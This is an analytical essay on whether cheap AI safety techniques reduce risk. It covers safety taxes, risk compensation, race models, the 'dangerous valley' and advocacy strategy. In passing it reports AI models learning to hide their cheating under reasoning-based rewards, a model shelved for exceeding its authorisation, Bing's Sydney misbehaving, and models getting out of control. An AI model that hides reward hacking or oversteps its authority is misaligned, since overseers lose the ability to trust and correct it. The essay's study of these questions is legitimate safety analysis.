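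The costs that companies accepted in 2026 make the first premise plausible, at least for techniques that someone is pressing them to use. The other premises are easier to dispute. If cheap techniques barely work, or companies would have invented them anyway, researchers who develop them have wasted some time. If companies respond to the research by taking more risk, or their critics respond by asking less of them, the research could make a catastrophe more likely.

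### Whether cheap techniques are enough

Yudkowsky estimates that a careful project would take at least 50% or two years longer, whichever is less. If he is right, a solution that slows a company by only 5% won't be enough. Others want the whole industry to slow down or stop. In 2023, as Gan notes, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In 2026, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, over 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow frontier AI.

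The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne give one reason to think that modest measures will fail. They argue in *AI Safety* that safety gets disproportionately harder as it approaches perfection, just as hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a target can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the target. Causing damage doesn't require this precision. Every safeguard also depends on people and devices that sometimes fail, so its reliability is limited. If the damage AI could do keeps growing, a technique that removes a fixed share of the risk will soon leave more risk than there was at the start. In the earlier example, techniques A and B together cut risk by 28%. If the next generation of models doubled the risk, it would be 44% higher than the original level even with both techniques in use.

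The objection is even stronger if a superintelligent AI can defeat any incomplete safeguard, because A and B would then achieve nothing against it. A researcher who thinks this is 50% likely should halve the expected benefit of A and B, from 28% to 14%.

Gan's model of three competing companies also suggests that effort is a poor substitute for time. If every company raised the share of its compute that goes to safety research from 5% to 25%, which would be expensive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%, compared with about 4% if all three kept to the same slower pace. The model assumes that half of what safety researchers learn needs no dedicated compute, and that the other half grows with the square root of the compute they get. Five times the compute therefore makes them learn 0.5 + (0.5 × √5) = 1.6 times as fast, whereas the slower pace gives them nearly four times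 as long. The model also assumes that researchers learn a fixed amount per month at a given level of compute, which a good new technique might change.

Supporters of cheap techniques can accept most of this. In the discussion of *Ten people on the inside*, one commenter preferred weak but cheap control measures to a more rigorous approach with a large safety tax, because a technique helps only if companies deploy it in time. Another reader of the post agreed but pointed out that alignment plans differ enormously in how much they could achieve, so a researcher's best choice may be a plan that helps in only a minority of futures. That is a good reason for some researchers to work on expensive techniques that few companies would use today.

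This objection counts mainly against expecting cheap techniques to make a superintelligence safe by themselves. They still have value, even for someone who wants a halt to AI development. A monitor that catches a model attempting sabotage gives governments evidence for stopping, and it offers some protection until they do. Greenblatt also estimates that the risk is highest in situations where hardly anyone would agree to a halt.

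### Techniques that pay for themselves

The cheapest techniques are also the ones companies are most likely to develop without help. People sometimes call a technique an alignment windfall if it makes AI safer and increases the company's profits within about a year. In Leike's terms, it has a negative tax. A company that finds one has a financial reason to use it, even if nobody there worries about catastrophe.

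*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) advises governments and charitable foundations to favour alignment work that reduces risk a lot relative to how much it increases usefulness. Companies tend to neglect such work because competition pushes them to spend on whatever gives them an advantage, usefulness is easier to measure than safety, and much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. If a foundation funds work that mainly improves a product, it may only replace money that the company would have spent.

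For example, suppose one technique would cut risk by 20%, but there is an 80% chance that companies would develop it in time anyway. An outsider who develops it then cuts risk by only 4% on average. If a second technique would cut risk by only 8%, but there is just a 10% chance that companies would develop it themselves, an outsider who works on it cuts risk by 7.2% on average.

*The case for a negative alignment tax* draws the opposite lesson and urges researchers to look for techniques that make AI both safer and more capable. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which every major developer uses, including some that seem to care little about alignment. It cites a 2022 Anthropic finding that this training made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters less capable but made larger ones more capable. The best imaginable technique would remove the risk of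 extinction and improve AI so much that companies would have to use it to stay competitive, and nobody would need to persuade them.

One commenter on the post pointed out that users still complain about refusals, so a model trained only to be helpful would probably seem more capable to many of them. Another said that spending on alignment should be compared with the best alternative use of the money. If a company spends $10 million on alignment and its model improves by 3%, but the same sum spent on ordinary training would have improved it by 5%, the company has given up two percentage points of improvement.

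A third commenter argued that alignment work may make today's products more useful on average, while a safe version of a far more powerful AI remains harder to build than a dangerous one. On this view, the success of human feedback is evidence only about today's products. The post's defenders accepted the distinction but replied that a technique that made safe AI more powerful would still push companies toward safety.

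Windfalls can also have drawbacks that appear later. The same post reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did four times better on a difficult test of resistance to jailbreaks, and presents this as evidence for rewarding each step of a model's reasoning. However, Baker's work at OpenAI suggests that rewards based on the reasoning can teach a model to hide its cheating. A company already profiting from a technique has little commercial reason to look for such a problem, so outsiders can help by testing the windfalls that companies adopt on their own.

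Outsiders may also find windfalls that companies have missed. A start-up that plans a month or two ahead won't spend a year on an unproven idea, and a company that finds something valuable may keep it secret from its rivals. But the clearest opportunity for outsiders is a technique that costs a company a little and mostly protects other people, because the company has no commercial reason to invent it but might agree to use it. Checks for covert sabotage by an internal model fit this description better than filters do. Anthropic's filter against weapons requests used too much compute, so the company had a financial reason to fix it, and its own researchers did.

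### Safetywashing

Critics of safety research also worry about safetywashing, which is work that appears to improve safety but mostly serves another purpose. Guest and colleagues use the word for work that a developer does mainly to appear safe, perhaps to improve its reputation or avoid regulation. *The case for a negative alignment tax* also applies it to capability improvements that researchers present as safety work but that have no real alignment benefit. This is a particular danger with techniques useful enough to justify their cost, because a company would want them even if they didn't improve safety.

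Scores on safety tests can mislead in the same way. Suppose a new training method raises a model's score on a test of truthfulness from 60 to 75, but a larger model trained without the method scores 74. Most of what the test measures is then general knowledge, which improves with each generation of models whether or not anyone works on safety. To find out what the method adds, researchers have to compare equally capable models, as OpenAI did when it compared the monitorability of large and small models.

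Safety research can speed up capability research too. A more useful model earns money for training the next one and may help engineers build it. Capability researchers also borrow ideas from safety research. One team working on models that handle longer texts wrote that it couldn't have done the work without inspiration from interpretability research, which studies how models work inside. But Guest and colleagues expect such borrowing to matter little overall, because so many people already work on capability directly.

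Guest and colleagues suggest that anyone who asks for public money for alignment research should have to explain how the project specifically reduces risk, and that other experts should try to find fault with the explanation. They also consider sharing some findings only with people who work on safeguards, but warn that this makes the findings harder to check. Reasonable people will still disagree about which research is especially good for safety. When Guest and colleagues listed kinds they thought qualified, some of their reviewers objected to the examples.

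The critique applies much less to cheap techniques that barely make an agent more capable, such as reading its records after it has finished a task. Training a model to follow instructions better plainly makes it more capable, so the developers of such a training method should have to show that it also reduces some danger.

### Spending the gain on speed

A driver with better brakes may drive faster. Economists and safety researchers call this risk compensation, and it can cancel the benefit of a safety technique or even reverse it. Suppose a technique halves the risk an AI developer creates for each unit of speed, and the developer responds by going 2.5 times as fast. Total risk is then

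0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 times what it was before

That is a 25% rise in total risk, even though each unit of progress carries half as much risk as before. If the developer had doubled its speed, total risk would have stayed the same, and with any smaller increase, it would have fallen.

A developer can go 2.5 times as fast only if it starts at 40% of full speed or less. A developer at 80% of full speed can go at most 1.25 times as fast, so the technique still reduces total risk to 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.625 of what it was. Even a company that stops all work for six weeks a year, and otherwise goes as fast as it can, is at about 88% of full speed. But a developer could also take more risk in other ways, for example by giving its AI agents access to more of its systems or dropping a human review.

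Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* uses the same model as GovAI's web app to describe how competition strengthens the effect. In its example, companies use a breakthrough in alignment to build more powerful systems and stay ahead of their rivals, so the systems they release several years later are just as risky as before.

The model includes a limit beyond which more performance becomes prohibitively expensive. Companies that care little about safety may already be at that limit. They can't take more risk to gain performance, so a safety improvement always reduces the danger from them. Somewhat careful companies can still take more risk, and a small safety improvement may only encourage them to do so. This is encouraging for research aimed at Shlegeris's ten concerned employees, whose company was never holding back for safety. The same technique might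 do less good at a more careful company.

In some versions of the model, a safety improvement increases total risk. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. It happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins the competition. Losing only part of the benefit is much more plausible.

How much a company compensates may also depend on whether it is ahead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but raised a participant's own chance of a setback if they won or tied. People's choices varied with their position in the race and their rivals' behaviour, as well as their attitude to risk. A company that has fallen behind might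 therefore use a safety improvement to develop faster, while a leader would keep the added safety. Real companies might show less restraint than the participants, who bore the danger themselves, because much of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on outsiders.

### A formal model of the safety tax

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, offers a way to estimate how much of a gain competing developers would give back. Performance and safety depend on how much compute a developer gives to each:

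performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, so a value of 9 means a 10% chance that it does. A and B measure how productive each kind of spending is, and α and β measure how quickly its returns diminish. The safety tax, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case everybody loses.

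Jensen and colleagues varied the price of compute but not the quality of safety techniques. A better technique would amount to a higher A, and their equations can be solved for that case too. Take two identical developers, with α, β and θ set to 0.5 and each developer's loss from a disaster set to half the value of the prize. Suppose each starts with a 10% chance of causing a disaster, so the chance that at least one does is 19%. If a new technique doubled A and neither developer changed its spending, the chance of disaster would fall to about 10%. But each now does best by spending about 30% less on safety and 18% more on performance, which brings the chance to about 12.5%. Competition therefore cancels roughly a quarter of the benefit, but the technique is still well worth developing.

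Cheaper compute may also erode the benefit over time. Jensen and colleagues found that it makes identical developers less safe whenever θ is greater than α/β. With α and β at 0.5 and θ at 1.5, doubling both kinds of compute multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster by 2^(0.5 − 0.75), or about 0.84. Four doublings halve the odds, which cancels the benefit of a technique that doubled A. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, that takes two years. Researchers would have to keep producing new techniques to prevent the danger from growing.

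A better technique could do real harm in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where two firms can either keep to the level of capability that counts as safe or race past it. Let g be the speed at which the safe level rises, as a share of the firms' top speed. Suppose the firms start level with each other at the safe limit, and that going past it brings a constant yearly risk of disaster. Each then earns at least as much when both keep to the safe pace as when both race only if

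yearly risk of disaster ≥ (1 − g) × yearly profit growth when both race

Say profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race, and g is 0.5, so the threshold is 5%. If racing brings a 6% yearly risk, both firms are better off at the safe pace, which carries no risk. Now suppose a cheap technique reduces the risk of racing to 4%. Both firms would earn more by racing, and if they did, the yearly risk would rise from zero to 4%. Over ten years, the chance of disaster would be about 33%.

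A technique that raises the safe level faster has the opposite effect. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the threshold falls to 3%, and the safe pace is better for both firms even when racing brings a risk of only 4%. So in this model, research helps firms cooperate if it makes more powerful AI safe to build, but can make racing more attractive if it only makes racing less dangerous.

The harm occurs only if the firms were keeping to the safe pace before the technique arrived. If they were already racing at a 6% risk, reducing the risk to 4% is an improvement. Firms that gave weight to everyone else's losses would also be harder to tempt into racing.

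### The dangerous valley

Risk compensation can happen without a race. A developer may refuse to release a very dangerous model but release a moderately dangerous one. An improvement in alignment can therefore make a model safe enough that its developer wants to release it, but not safe enough for the release to be good for society. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley problem.

Suppose releasing a model would be worth $10 billion to its developer and $30 billion to society as a whole. A catastrophe would cost the developer $50 billion, which is everything it has, and would cost society $1,000 billion. The developer gains from a release if the chance of catastrophe is below 10/50 = 20%. Society gains only if the chance is below 30/1,000 = 3%. The valley is the range between 3% and 20%, where the developer gains from a release but society loses.

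If the chance of disaster starts at 30%, the developer keeps the model to itself and nobody gets hurt. If a cheap technique cuts the chance to 15%, the developer releases the model, and society's expected loss is (0.15 × $1,000 billion) − $30 billion = $120 billion. A second technique that cut the chance to 2% would turn this into an expected gain of $10 billion. The first technique might therefore be harmful unless the second follows quickly.

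If the developer would have released the model at 30% anyway, the problem disappears and the first technique saves society an expected $150 billion. Shlegeris expects companies to impose risks that regulators would consider insane. If he is right, most companies are already in the valley and any improvement helps. The danger comes from developers that are careful enough to hold a model back but would release it before it is safe for everyone. OpenAI may have been in this position when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for not reliably staying within its authorisation. A cheap technique that fixed most of that behaviour might have led the company to release the model with the rest unfixed.

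Guest and colleagues suggest remedies that don't depend on developers' caution. A regulator could license risky models and refuse those that society wouldn't accept. Companies could commit to sharing very large profits, which would make a release less tempting. Better security would stop reckless groups from stealing a model that its developer had decided not to release. The problem can also arise before a release, when a technique makes a training run look safe enough for a company to start or continue it.

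### The doomed climber

Cappelen and colleagues take the worry further and ask whether safety measures in general might make things worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall at some point. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. With chalk she will climb higher before she falls, so it is kinder to refuse.

Cappelen and colleagues' argument about AI has the same form. Its first premise is that AI will at some point fail seriously, which they define as directly causing at least 10,000 deaths. They expect the outcome to be worse the more powerful AI is when it first fails, and safety measures postpone that failure until AI is more powerful. The conclusion is that people shouldn't adopt safety measures, because they shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and invite readers to find the false premise.

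The assumption most likely to be wrong is that failure is certain. Suppose that AI will cause 10,000 deaths without a technique. With the technique, there is a 60% chance that it never fails seriously and a 40% chance that it fails later and causes 20,000 deaths. The technique reduces expected deaths to 8,000, even though a failure would kill twice as many people as having no technique. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety would have to improve faster than danger grows, and that even if the two stayed level on average, danger would sometimes get ahead. Their reply is persuasive if AI becomes more powerful without limit, but much weaker if people stop at some level of power or gain enough control before then.

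The argument also fails if safeguards reduce the damage enough. Cappelen and colleagues concede this in the case of a climber who has handles fixed to the rock, which help her climb and give her something to grab when she slips. Limiting which systems an AI agent can reach works similarly, because it makes failures rarer and contains those that still happen.

Postponing a failure also doesn't always mean that it happens to a more powerful AI. That depends on what developers do with the extra time. If a monitor reveals small problems and the company slows down to fix them, its AI may be no more powerful when a serious failure comes. The premise does hold if the company treats a year without accidents as permission to speed up, and in that case the climber is a fair analogy for risk compensation.

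The argument applies to expensive techniques as well as cheap ones. An expensive monitor that postponed failure would be just as bad as a cheap one, and possibly worse if it worked better. The only exceptions are measures that keep AI from becoming more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible conclusions, but leave the policy question open.

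### Asking companies for less

If researchers announce that a company can do a lot of good with 3% of its compute and no inconvenience to anyone, its chief executive may conclude that nothing more is necessary. Shlegeris thinks fears like this are one reason why people rarely discuss companies that will adopt only measures that demand little of them. People outside the companies don't want to change what the public considers a reasonable request. Some also hope that if a large request is refused, a smaller one will look like a compromise. Staff inside the companies keep quiet because saying honestly how little delay their employer would tolerate would make it sound reckless.

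He thinks this silence has given many people who work on AI safety a false picture of what will happen, and leads them to spend too much effort on strict approaches such as safety cases. But a false picture might still be useful in a negotiation. Suppose an advocate can ask a company for techniques A and B, which would cut risk by 28% and which the company will certainly accept, or hold out for all three, which would cut it by 64%. If the company refuses all three, it will adopt only A, for a cut of 10%. Holding out gives a larger cut on average only if the chance of success is above one in three, because (1/3 × 64) + (2/3 × 10) = 28. An advocate with strong public support should hold out, but ten employees with little influence probably shouldn't.

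Cheap techniques could also weaken demands for safety by preventing small, visible failures. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, behaved so badly that many people started to take misalignment seriously. Guest and colleagues think Microsoft could have prevented much of this with existing methods, and that it may have been good for the world that it didn't. Those methods might not have worked on more capable systems, so using them would have reassured people without necessarily making later systems safer. In 2026, OpenAI paused its training only after its models had visibly got out of control, which makes this objection harder to dismiss.

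Scandals caused by unsafe models can serve as warnings, and researchers can try to keep the warning while they remove the harm. A monitor does this if the company publishes what the monitor catches. A training method that makes bad behaviour rare is more likely to hide the warning, especially if it also makes the model better at passing tests. Guest and colleagues recommend that researchers state which dangers a technique addresses and whether they expect it to work on more capable systems, and that independent experts check these claims.

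A similar conflict arises over where people concerned about AI safety should work. Cheap techniques need somebody inside the company to run them, but employees who leave can criticise it openly. A reader of *Ten people on the inside* asked whether the post implied that fewer safety staff should quit in protest. One commenter replied that they usually advised people not to leave a company with very few safety staff, and that most of those who had left hadn't directly criticised their employers. Another counted about six people who had publicly condemned OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. Each of them gave up the chance to run a monitor there but gained a better chance of changing what the public demands.

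In his 2026 post for Redwood Research, Shlegeris writes that he is "less into this theory of change" than when he described the ten employees, and relatively more in favour of pushing companies to make larger sacrifices. He still considers it reasonably likely that a few people using cheap techniques will prevent an important part of the risk, and he wants researchers to notice when a technique would be very expensive or inconvenient. But he worries that years of imagining himself in a company's position have made him focus too much on what to do with little influence and not enough on changing how companies handle dangerous AI. The pauses of 2026 lend this worry some support, because they went well beyond what ten employees could have imposed.
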